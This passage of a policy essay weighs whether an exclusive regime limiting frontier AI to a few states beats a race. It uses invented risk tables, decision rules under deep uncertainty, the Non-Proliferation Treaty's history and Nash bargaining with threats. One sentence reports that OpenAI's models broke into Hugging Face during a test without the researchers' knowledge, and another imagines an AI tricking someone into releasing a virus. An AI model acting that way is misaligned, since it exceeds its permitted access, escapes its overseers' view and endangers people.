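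The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and five remained above that level with mitigations. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the chance of the gravest harms, including dangerous AI capabilities, at about one in five. MIT Sloan reports a figure of 12% for dangerous capabilities with mitigations. If the two figures describe the same risk, mitigation lowers it by roughly eight percentage points.

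A defender of exclusion can't simply apply this figure to the invented example, even though it exceeds the five points the regime needs there. The MIT study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less than losing all the benefits of AI. More importantly, the mitigations don't require exclusion. Governments could adopt them at home or as part of a regime open to everyone. The study is evidence that safety measures help, but it doesn't establish whether restricting frontier AI to a few states would help further.

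None of these sources estimates the risk under an exclusive regime and compares it with the risk under a race, an inclusive regime or a halt. Any such estimate relies on a model or on judgement.

### How the verdict changes with the race's risk

If everyone accepts every number in the invented table except the race's 20% chance of catastrophe, each group has its own break-even risk.

*Race-risk thresholds (invented numbers)*

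| Whose value counts | Exclusion is better than the race if the race's risk is above |
|---|---|
| Member states | 0% (exclusion is always better) |
| Poorer states | 5% |
| The total for all three groups | 9.5% |
| Capable excluded states | 32% |

People who disagree only about the race's risk of catastrophe can therefore reach opposite verdicts. Suppose three analysts borrow the quartiles of the AI Impacts survey, 1%, 10% and 25%, as estimates of that risk. The first would find a higher total for the race, 207.9 against 190 for the regime. The second would prefer the regime by one unit, and the third would prefer it by a wide margin. The median is so close to the threshold only by accident of the invented numbers. On all three estimates, the capable excluded states would be better off in the race and the members would be better off under exclusion.

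The 9.5% threshold also depends on the other entries in the table. If the regime's own risk were 10% instead of 5%, the threshold would rise to about 14%. If the regime's risk stayed at 5% but a catastrophe also destroyed 1,000 units of existing value, the threshold would fall to 5.8%.

### Four ways to decide without agreed odds

Analysts call uncertainty deep when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model used to calculate them. The risk from frontier AI fits this description because some experts reject attempts to estimate it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Nobody can use repeated trials to test an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction.

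Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Suppose the choice is between the race and the exclusive regime, and people agree only that the race's risk of catastrophe is between 1% and 25%. The race's total is then 207.9 at 1% risk and 157.5 at 25%, while the regime's stays at 190.

**Expected value** averages the possible totals, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks a risk of 1% is three times as likely to be correct as a risk of 25% gets an average risk of 7%. That gives the race a total of 195.3, which is higher than the regime's. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely gets an average risk of 13% and a total of 182.7, which is below the regime's. This is the natural rule when people know the odds, but here the result depends on the weights, and people disagree about those.

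**Maximin** means choosing the option with the best worst case. A catastrophe is the worst event under any arrangement, so the rule is only useful for comparing the worst credible estimates. These are 157.5 for the race and 190 for the regime, so maximin favors the regime. The rule requires no weights, but it makes no allowance for how far-fetched the worst estimate is. A single credible estimate that puts the race's risk above 9.5% is enough to rule out the race, even if many more plausible estimates favor it.

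**Minimax regret** selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in hindsight. The race's maximum regret is 32.5 units, which occurs if its risk is 25%. The regime's is 17.9, which occurs if the race's risk is 1%, so the rule selects the regime. If the highest credible risk were 15%, the race's maximum regret would fall to 11.5 and the rule would select the race.

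The last approach ranks one option above the other only if it does better across the whole range of probabilities. The race does better at probabilities below 9.5% and the regime does better above that, so this approach doesn't rank them. That is frustrating for a government that has to act, but it shows that the available evidence doesn't settle the choice.

*Which arrangement each rule favours, judged by the total (invented numbers)*

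| Credible range for the race's risk | Expected value, with the low end three times as likely as the high end | Maximin | Minimax regret | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8% | Race | Race | Race | Race |
| 1–15% | Race | Exclusive regime | Race | No verdict |
| 1–25% | Race | Exclusive regime | Exclusive regime | No verdict |
| 10–25% | Exclusive regime | Exclusive regime | Exclusive regime | Exclusive regime |

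The rules disagree only in the two middle rows, where the range includes risks well above and well below the threshold. For the members and the capable excluded states, the rules agree in every row because no range crosses either group's threshold, so a better decision rule would not reconcile the two groups.

Under minimax regret, a dispute over whether inclusion is feasible can also affect how exclusion compares with a race. With a range of 1–15%, the race ranks above the exclusive regime. If the inclusive regime, with its total of 207, becomes feasible, the race's largest regret rises to 28.5, because a government that chose the race could have had the inclusive regime instead. The exclusive regime's largest regret stays at 17.9. The inclusive regime now ranks first, but the exclusive regime also ranks above the race, although neither of those two has changed.

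### Precaution on both sides

A defender of exclusion might say that nobody should wait for agreement on the odds of catastrophe when the stakes are this high. Under the 1992 climate convention, governments likewise should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action on climate change where the damage could be serious or irreversible. This is a strong argument against doing nothing about frontier AI, because conclusive proof of the danger might come only when the catastrophe happens.

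The case for an exclusive regime based on catastrophe risk is weaker because concentrating frontier AI in a few hands could be catastrophic too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn a world without a central authority into a hierarchy with itself at the top. They also cite James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government could dominate weaker countries or its own citizens without defeating its nuclear rivals. In the AI Impacts survey, roughly 70% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned that authoritarian rulers would use AI to control their populations, according to Portfolio. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

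In the MIT study, competitive dynamics were among the five most severe harms that experts expected, but not among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. Power centralisation is on both lists, and one expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". An exclusive regime would reduce competition by centralising power, so it might replace a risk that ordinary measures can reduce with one that they can't. However, the study's broad definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of wealth, so its figure is not an estimate of the chance of tyranny.

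In the invented example, the regime can add some danger of this kind and still have the higher total if the race is risky enough. With a race risk of 20%, the regime has the higher total as long as its own risk from all causes is below 16%. Its original risk was 5%, which leaves 11 percentage points for the dangers of concentration. With a race risk of 10%, only half a point is left for them.

People could overthrow past tyrannies because those governments needed soldiers, police and clerks, who might refuse to obey. A government that used AI systems for that work would be less vulnerable to refusals, so its rule might last much longer. Defenders of an exclusive regime therefore can't assume that tyranny, unlike extinction, is reversible. Extinction would still be worse, but a cautious person could not treat concentrated power as the safe option.

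Applying precaution consistently may mean choosing a halt. Suppose that the race and the exclusive regime could each have a risk as high as 30%, and that inclusion is unavailable. The worst total would be 147 for the race and 140 for the exclusive regime, against 151.5 for the halt. Under maximin, the halt would be the best choice if its risk really is close to 1%. Anyone who expects secret projects would doubt that figure, and might find that all three options have a frightening worst case.

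Precaution is more useful for choosing measures that reduce one danger without adding to the other, such as outside inspection of the members' own laboratories or an expiry date for the exclusion. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that fixed time limits are easy to verify and have good precedents. But companies that expect the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to race.

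### Evidence that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be to ask experts the same question about each option. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over a period such as 25 years, once with an agreement in place and once with it terminated. A survey could ask the same experts about an exclusive regime, an inclusive one, a halt and no regime, using the same definition of catastrophe throughout. The answers would still be opinions, but they would address how much the risk differs between the options. Finke expects that states might reject such estimates anyway, because a government may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or may be more or less cautious. The survey also wouldn't settle who should choose the estimate.

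An alarming event can raise the estimated risk both with and without an exclusive regime, without showing whether the regime would reduce it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. This is a reason to raise estimates of the danger from frontier AI, including under exclusion, since OpenAI would almost certainly be inside an American-led regime. Evidence about how developers behave under different conditions would help more. If companies repeatedly cut safety tests when a rival was about to release a model, and did so less often when inspectors were present, the case for a regime with inspectors would be stronger.

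Researchers can also test the steps in a predicted catastrophe, which partly answers the complaint that such predictions are unfalsifiable. In Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the work depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and would probably fail. Controlled studies of how much AI helps people with harmless laboratory tasks could show who is closer to the truth. If AI helps a lot, there is more reason to limit who has it.

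Progress in safety research could weaken the case for exclusion. Finke describes a proposal to extract the algorithms inside a neural network and prove that they meet safety requirements. If this worked and every state could use it, every arrangement would become less risky, and the regime's members would find it harder to claim that only they can be trusted. Companies and governments would also have a stake in the findings. Finke warns that some would work to meet the official conditions for lifting restrictions whether or not the danger had passed, while others might try to keep the restrictions after it had passed.

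A government deciding which studies to fund could start from the thresholds. In the invented example, raising the estimate of the race's risk from 8% to 11% would reverse the verdict on the total, while raising it from 12% to 20% would change nobody's verdict. The capable excluded states would have a reason to prefer exclusion only if there were evidence that the risk was above 32%.

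## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty's negotiators compared it with

The NPT, concluded in 1968, is the one large case in which governments defended an unequal regime with a forecast of what would happen without it, and enough time has passed to assess that forecast. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear industry.

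The governments involved used different baselines. American leaders compared the treaty with a world of many nuclear powers. Non-aligned states compared it with a treaty that would also restrain the existing nuclear powers, and some American allies compared it with options they already had inside the Western alliance.

A more equal arrangement, the Baruch Plan, had failed long before the treaty was negotiated. The United States proposed it to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, so no state would have kept a bomb of its own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American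 dominance. By the 1960s both superpowers had large arsenals, and neither was offering to hand them over.

### Kennedy's warning

At a news conference in March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban, since the Geneva talks had stalled. Kennedy replied that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons, and he called this the greatest possible danger.

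His first reason was that nations have fought throughout history and hate to accept defeat, so widely available weapons would probably be used. His second was that a country might need only 10 or 15 tests to build a bomb two or three times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

Kennedy gave this warning while arguing for a test ban, though it is often treated as a prediction of what the NPT averted. He said all this might happen "unless we are successful" in getting a ban. Five months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial one, which still allowed underground tests, so his condition was partly met before anyone had drafted the NPT.

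Like the race baseline for AI, the argument justifies unequal rules by pointing to something worse. Excluded states could also accept part of it out of self-interest, because a country that gives up the bomb gains some safety if its neighbours give it up too, whatever the superpowers do. That gain was largest for a country whose rivals could have built a bomb but had not yet done so, and smallest for one whose main rival already had one.

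### A treaty that would bind the nuclear powers too

The United States and the Soviet Union presented their drafts in Geneva to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. Eight of its members belonged to neither alliance, among them India, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Sweden. In 1965 the eight argued that any ban on spreading nuclear weapons should come with, or at least lead to, steps to halt the arms race and cut existing stocks.

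The UN General Assembly's Resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), adopted on 19 November 1965, set out principles for the negotiation. The treaty was to balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards disarmament, and have no loopholes through which either group could spread the weapons. From then on, non-aligned governments could compare each draft with terms the Assembly had already approved.

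India pressed the comparison furthest. Its delegates said that a superpower adding to its own arsenal was also a form of proliferation, and that a treaty which ignored this would restrict only countries without nuclear weapons. They wanted the same treaty to require the nuclear powers to stop making weapons. India also had particular reason to worry about China, which had fought a border war with it in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The draft would have let China keep its weapons while forbidding India to build any. India never signed, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. That suggests its delegates were also protecting India's option to build weapons, even though the inequality they complained of was real.

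The non-aligned alternative seems to have been feasible. The superpowers would not write limits on their own arsenals into this treaty, but in 1972 they signed agreements limiting their strategic weapons. The obstacle in 1968 was therefore mostly their unwillingness, which the nuclear powers could not fairly cite as a reason for others to accept less.

### What the allies already had

West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but it still hoped for a share in another country's. One possibility was a NATO nuclear force crewed and controlled by several countries. At the same news conference where he warned about the spread of nuclear weapons, Kennedy said that his envoy was discussing this force with European governments. He described it as a response to a need the Europeans had raised, not as essential to American security.

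The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that left room for such a force, and Washington dropped the plan in the mid-1960s. For Bonn, the draft treaty therefore meant losing a possibility that an American president had recently raised. West German politicians also feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets, while the American and British nuclear industries escaped the same scrutiny.

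Italy shared several of these worries and disliked making a permanent commitment. In 1965 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had suggested that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons for a fixed period and regain the freedom to acquire them if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament. This plan would have left the non-nuclear states with a way to enforce the bargain.

These allies used a non-moralized baseline. They had to claim only that signing would leave them with fewer options than they had before, not that they had a right to a nuclear force.

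### How Articles IV and VI answered them

The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which was not binding. Mexico, Sweden and others objected, and the next draft, in January 1968, included an article on disarmament. In the final treaty, the negotiators made some concession to each of the rival comparisons.

| What governments compared the treaty with | What they got | What was still missing |
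|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear power without new restrictions | Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and tells parties to help one another with equipment and knowledge | Any fixed amount of help, and equal inspection of the nuclear powers |
| A treaty that also restrained the nuclear powers | Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | A deadline, a required result and inspectors |
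| A share in a NATO nuclear force | American weapons could stay in allied countries under American control, and allies gained a voice in planning | Any control over the weapons |
| Freedom to reconsider later | A first term of 25 years, and a right to withdraw on three months' notice | A right to build weapons while still a party if the nuclear powers did not disarm |

Article IV gave non-nuclear states something close to what they would have had without the treaty, except that they had to accept inspections. Article VI gave them less, because it only required the nuclear powers to hold talks at some point, and nobody would inspect those powers' arsenals in the meantime. Non-nuclear states had to renounce the bomb as soon as they joined, and inspectors would check that they had. The balance of duties that Resolution 2028 called for therefore depended on what the nuclear powers did later.

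On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and India, Brazil and France abstained. The result doesn't show which baseline the treaty's supporters used. A government could have voted yes because it thought the treaty was fair, or because it thought the treaty was unfair but better than no treaty.

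Some important governments had no vote. West Germany was not yet a UN member, and Beijing was not represented because the government in Taipei still held China's seat. West Germany and Italy signed the treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975.

### How the forecast fared

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, the five in the treaty plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is well below Kennedy's 15 to 25. But the years he named make a better test than the present, as does his earlier forecast in a 1960 presidential debate with Richard Nixon.

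| Date | Kennedy's figure | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 with a nuclear capacity (forecast in 1960) | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 (forecast in 1963) | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 (forecast in 1963) | 6, or 7 with Israel |

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so the date it acquired them is uncertain. "Capacity" in the 1960 forecast could also mean the ability to build a bomb, and more countries had that ability than had bombs.

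The treaty came into force in March 1970, so it can't have caused the shortfall of 1964 and can explain little of the one in 1970, although some governments may have held back during the talks. In 1970 there were only about half as many nuclear powers as Kennedy had feared. Either the forecast was too high, or something other than the treaty was restraining states, or both.

Many later experts and officials also expected a cascade of new nuclear states, as Potter (2010) noted in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*. He thought many of these forecasts relied on assumptions that took little account of research into why countries had given up the bomb in the past. Fifteen years later, there were still nine nuclear states.

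### Did the treaty cause the low number?

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes an argument that the treaty has limited the spread. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. Inspections also let governments see what their neighbours are doing, which makes cheating riskier and gives each government less reason to arm out of fear.

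The record is impressive, but the second part is easier to achieve than it sounds. North Korea joined the treaty, broke its rules, announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb in 2006. Because it left before the test, it doesn't count as a country that built the bomb under the treaty.

There are also at least four rival explanations for the low number:

- **Alliances.** West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, and so had less need of a bomb.
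- **Pressure.** South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was working towards a bomb. It gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium only after Washington put the alliance in question.
- **Cost.** A weapons programme takes money and scientists that a country could use elsewhere. Sweden had explored a bomb since the 1940s and dropped the idea amid high costs and opposition at home.
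- **Self-selection.** States that don't want the bomb lose little by promising not to build one. South Africa, for example, built six weapons outside the treaty and joined in 1991, after it had dismantled them.

Self-selection can make an ineffective treaty look effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 states have little interest in the bomb and a 2% chance of trying to build one, while the other 20 are keen and have a 40% chance. If 76 of the first group and 4 of the second join a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour, about 3.9% of members will try to build a bomb, compared with 32.4% of non-members, which is about eight times the rate.

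Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. They estimated how inclined each state was to make treaty commitments and took that into account when they compared members with non-members. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the claim that the treaty only recorded choices states had already made.

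CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, however, questions whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. It cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's own summary of 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary. A correction for self-selection works only if researchers can measure what makes states join, and a government's private interest in a bomb is hard to measure. Nearly every state is also now a member, so few non-members are left for comparison.

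Another difficulty is that these studies compare members with non-members in a world that has the treaty, whereas Kennedy's kind of argument compares that world with one without it. The two comparisons can differ greatly because the treaty may also affect states that stay out. If suppliers refuse to sell sensitive equipment to a non-member, for instance, the treaty restrains that state too, and comparing the two groups will understate the total effect. Even if we had an accurate estimate of how ratification affects one country, we still could not work out from it how many nuclear powers there would have been without the treaty.

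Other scholars' explanations centre on great-power pressure. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat the regime as collusion between the superpowers. Each would have liked to stop the other's allies from getting nuclear weapons while being more lenient with its own, but both did better by restraining their own allies and cooperating against states that resisted. On this account, the treaty could still matter as a way for the superpowers to coordinate, but most of the pressure behind it came from them.

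That would affect the treaty's legitimacy even if the number of nuclear states were the same. A country benefits from the treaty if it forgoes nuclear weapons because inspections have reassured it about its neighbours. If it forgoes them because its protector threatened to withdraw its protection, it may be no better off, although the rest of the world may be safer.

### The 2026 review conference

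At review conferences held about every five years, the treaty's parties still argue over whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain. The most recent conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty remains in force with 191 parties, and the next review is due in 2031.

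The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Many other states wanted the text to express concern about the International Atomic Energy Agency board's finding that Iran had breached its inspection agreement. So each side could accuse the other of violating what the treaty was meant to protect.

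Disarmament divided the conference too. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The last version no longer called for a successor to New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. It also omitted the statement that the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 does not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely.

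Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, which had demanded a balanced treaty in the 1960s, joined Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa in complaining that the nuclear powers had been too inflexible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers they were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises regardless. In November, Khotcholava still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

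Flatoff and Kimball describe general support for the treaty throughout the conference, so the criticism does not mean the critics would prefer a world without it. These states complain that the nuclear powers have not delivered what Article VI offered them, and keeping the number of nuclear states low does not resolve that complaint. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, the treaty may do well on comparative benefit but badly on integrity, because its most privileged members do not act in line with its stated goals.

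### What carries over to AI

The NPT is one case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Hatz reports that scholars who use the nuclear analogy acknowledge both problems. They also list differences between the technologies: private companies lead in AI, software is harder to inspect than uranium, and governments disagree about the risk in a way they did not after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison still helps identify what is unlikely to work.

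The first warning for a defender of an exclusive AI regime is that the forecast may be wrong. Kennedy's figures for 1975 were roughly two to three times too high. In the invented table, the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, well above the 9.5% break-even point. If that 20% were too high by the same factor as Kennedy's forecast, the true figure would be between 6% and 9.3%, and the race would be the better option. There is no reason to think AI forecasters make errors of the same size, or even in the same direction. But an error that large would be enough to change the conclusion, so the defender should state in advance what the forecast assumes and by what date it should come true.

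Article VI also suggests that a promise to widen an AI regime's membership later, with no date or test attached, would probably leave excluded states with the same grievance. Members could instead commit to admitting any state that meets a published safety standard or, as Fanfani proposed, let the restrictions lapse if they miss a deadline. They could also accept inspections themselves from the first day, which the nuclear powers did not do. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe that Hatz describes, partly follows this approach. Its members would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits widely, while restricting supplies to states that stay out.

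Boudreaux and colleagues also argue, in Hatz's summary, that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They doubt that a broad AI agreement will come before the major powers reach a similar understanding. An exclusive regime led by the United States without China would lack that understanding, and China would see it more as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

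Finally, the number of nuclear powers is only a rough measure of the danger Kennedy feared, which was nuclear war. The nine nuclear powers still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, and some are enlarging their stocks. An AI regime could likewise keep the number of frontier developers at two or three while those developers built increasingly dangerous systems. Its defenders would need to show that the risk of catastrophe had fallen, not just that there were few developers.

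## How powerful states can worsen the alternative during bargaining

Kennedy warned of a world he was trying to prevent, but a government that wants an exclusive AI regime may also be able to make the world without it worse. If a regime is legitimate because it does better than the alternative, its founders can strengthen their case by improving the regime or, perhaps more easily, by damaging the alternative, which would create the problem they claim the regime solves.

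### How threats change a bargain

In economics, the disagreement point is what each side gets if talks fail. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational people would divide the gains from cooperating. He assumed that they would waste nothing, that people in identical positions would get equal shares, that the units used to measure each person's payoff make no difference, and that removing an option nobody would have chosen changes nothing. The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the division with the largest product of their gains over the disagreement point.

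Suppose two sides can share 100 units if they agree, and each gets 20 if they don't. An equal split gives each a gain of 30, and 30 × 30 = 900. A split of 55 and 45 gives gains of 35 and 25, whose product is only 875, so Nash's rule selects 50 and 50. When the sides can divide the units freely, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two disagreement payoffs, then

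first side's share = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these commitments set the disagreement point. Suppose the stronger side can commit to an action that would leave it with 10 and the other side with nothing. The formula now gives the stronger side 55 and the weaker side 45. A threat improves a side's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. In this case, the weaker side would lose 20 units and the stronger side only 10.

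The threat also makes the agreement look more generous. In the original bargain, the weaker side got 50 units, which was 30 more than it would have had without a deal. After the threat it gets only 45, but it would have nothing without a deal, so its gain rises to 45. Anyone who judged the agreement by its benefit over the alternative would think the weaker side had done better.

The weaker side may have threats of its own. If it could threaten a response that would lower its own payoff by a further 5 units and the stronger side's by 15, both would end up at −5 without a deal, and the split would return to 50 and 50. Neither side would have gained from the threats, but a breakdown would be much worse for both.

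Nash assumed that the sides could bind themselves to their threats. But if the talks failed, the stronger side would rather keep its 20 units than carry out its threat and drop to 10, so the weaker side might not believe the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties who can make contracts deal with each other repeatedly, as states usually do.

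Threats can also wreck a negotiation. In the model proposed in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), tougher bargaining always brings some risk of breakdown. In the example above, the stronger side gets 55 if its threat works and 10 if the talks collapse. If it would get 50 for certain without the threat, the threat is worth making only if it creates less than a one-in-nine chance of collapse.

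### Cutting off the chips

The invented figures in the first section's table illustrate how a threat could affect the case for an exclusive AI regime. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the capable excluded states valued the race at 56 and the regime at 47.5.

Now suppose the prospective members announce that they will cut chip supplies to these states unless the regime goes ahead. This lowers the states' race benefit from 70 to 50, and the value of the race to them falls to 0.8 × 50 = 40. The regime is still worth 47.5, but compared with the race it is now a gain of 7.5 instead of a loss of 8.5. A smaller cut would also have worked, since any race benefit below about 59.4 makes the regime look better.

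*Effect of the chip threat (invented numbers)*

| | Before the threat | After the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Race value to the capable excluded states | 56 | 40 |
| Regime's value to them | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| They prefer the regime if the race's risk is above | 32% | 5% |
| The regime has the higher total if the race's risk is above | 9.5% | 0% |

The last row assumes that the cut does not affect anyone else's benefits. The race's total benefit then falls from 210 to 190, which equals the regime's expected total. The regime therefore has a higher expected total than a race with any risk, even one that is safer than the regime. Its defenders no longer need to show that it prevents catastrophes, because they have reduced the race's benefits.

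If the members would cut supplies only in a race, the threat would not affect the other two baselines, an inclusive regime and a halt. The capable excluded states would still do worse under exclusion than under either of them. A defender who compares the regime only with a race therefore uses the comparison that is easiest to manipulate.

The members could then truthfully tell the excluded states that they would be worse off without the regime, but only because the members had made it true, as Cohen's kidnapper did. The members would also be damaging an option that those states already had, which goes further than refusing to join something better.

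Capable excluded states can make threats too. Suppose they threaten to skimp on safety unless they get better terms, and skimping would raise the race's risk from 20% to 30%. The race's value would fall from 80 to 70 for the members and from 56 to 49 for the capable excluded states. If the two groups could divide the gains from an agreement freely, Nash's rule would give the capable excluded states another 1.5 units, because the members' race value would fall by more. The poorer states' race value would also fall, from 32 to 28, although they are not part of this bargain.

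### Should threats count?

Nash's solution describes what rational bargainers might settle on. Calling the result fair is a further claim, which the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite made using an example of two musicians in neighbouring rooms. The pianist hates it when both play at once, while the trumpeter minds it less. Braithwaite concluded that the trumpeter should get more evenings to play alone because he could better tolerate a breakdown in bargaining.

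John Rawls replied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". The trumpeter's tolerance for noise gives him power over the pianist without strengthening his claim to the evenings. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that fair conditions for an agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. He puts political power, wealth and native endowments in the same category as threats.

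Rawls was writing about citizens of one society, who he thought should meet as free and equal persons. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he applied a similar thought experiment to relations between peoples. Their representatives choose principles without knowing how strong their own people are, so they would be unlikely to agree that whoever controls AI chips may set the terms.

A serious reply to Rawls is that bargaining power influences many agreements that people accept as binding, such as wage settlements. If the point of moral rules is to benefit everyone who follows them, powerful parties may have no reason to accept rules that ignore their power. An AI regime also doesn't protect anyone from the leading AI states if those states refuse to join it.

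David Gauthier, who did think morality rests on mutual advantage, tried to keep threats out of the bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that bargaining must start from a position that nobody has improved by making others worse off. His proviso, adapted from Locke, forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Someone counts as worse off if they fare worse than they would have in the other party's absence. In the 100-unit example, the stronger side could not use the threat to reduce the weaker side to nothing, so the split would return to 50 and 50.

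Gauthier's argument for the proviso appeals to rational self-interest and does not depend on sympathy for the weak. He imagined masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both groups would gain, since the masters would save the cost of guards and the slaves would no longer be whipped. But once the slaves were free, they would have no reason to keep serving. People don't willingly keep an agreement whose terms reflect earlier coercion, so a rational party that wants lasting cooperation should not bargain from a position gained by coercion.

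This argument is weaker when the stronger party can keep enforcing the terms. The masters in Gauthier's story gave up their guards, so they needed willing compliance. An exclusive AI regime that tracks chips and inspects data centres would need it less.

The proviso also protects states less than it seems to. Under it, as under Frankfurt's subtraction baseline, chip-producing countries do no harm by declining to sell their own chips, so it would allow a group of producers to exploit an excluded state's dependence on them. Rawls's objection covers that dependence too, but it requires powerful states to give up much more.

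### Factories that made more waste gas

Carbon markets provide measured evidence of how people behave when they can profit from a worse baseline. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) paid projects in developing countries for cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Because HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas, destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide.

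At a credit price of €10, a typical plant could earn about €3.50 in credits for each kilogram of refrigerant it made. Destroying the waste gas cost about €0.09, and the refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60. The scheme rewarded inefficient production, because a plant that made 100 tonnes of refrigerant would earn 35,100 credits if its waste gas amounted to 3% of output, but only 12,870 if it amounted to 1.1%.

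The UN regulators saw the danger, so they excluded new plants, capped the output that could earn credits at its past level, and capped the waste rate at 3% or the plant's lowest past rate, whichever was lower. But Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Total refrigerant production also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules.

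Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) reports, using the plants' own reports, that most plants ran at or just above the waste rate that earned them the most credits. Two plants operated for periods after using up their quota, and both had much lower waste rates in those periods. Another plant cut or stopped production when it reached its annual quota and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

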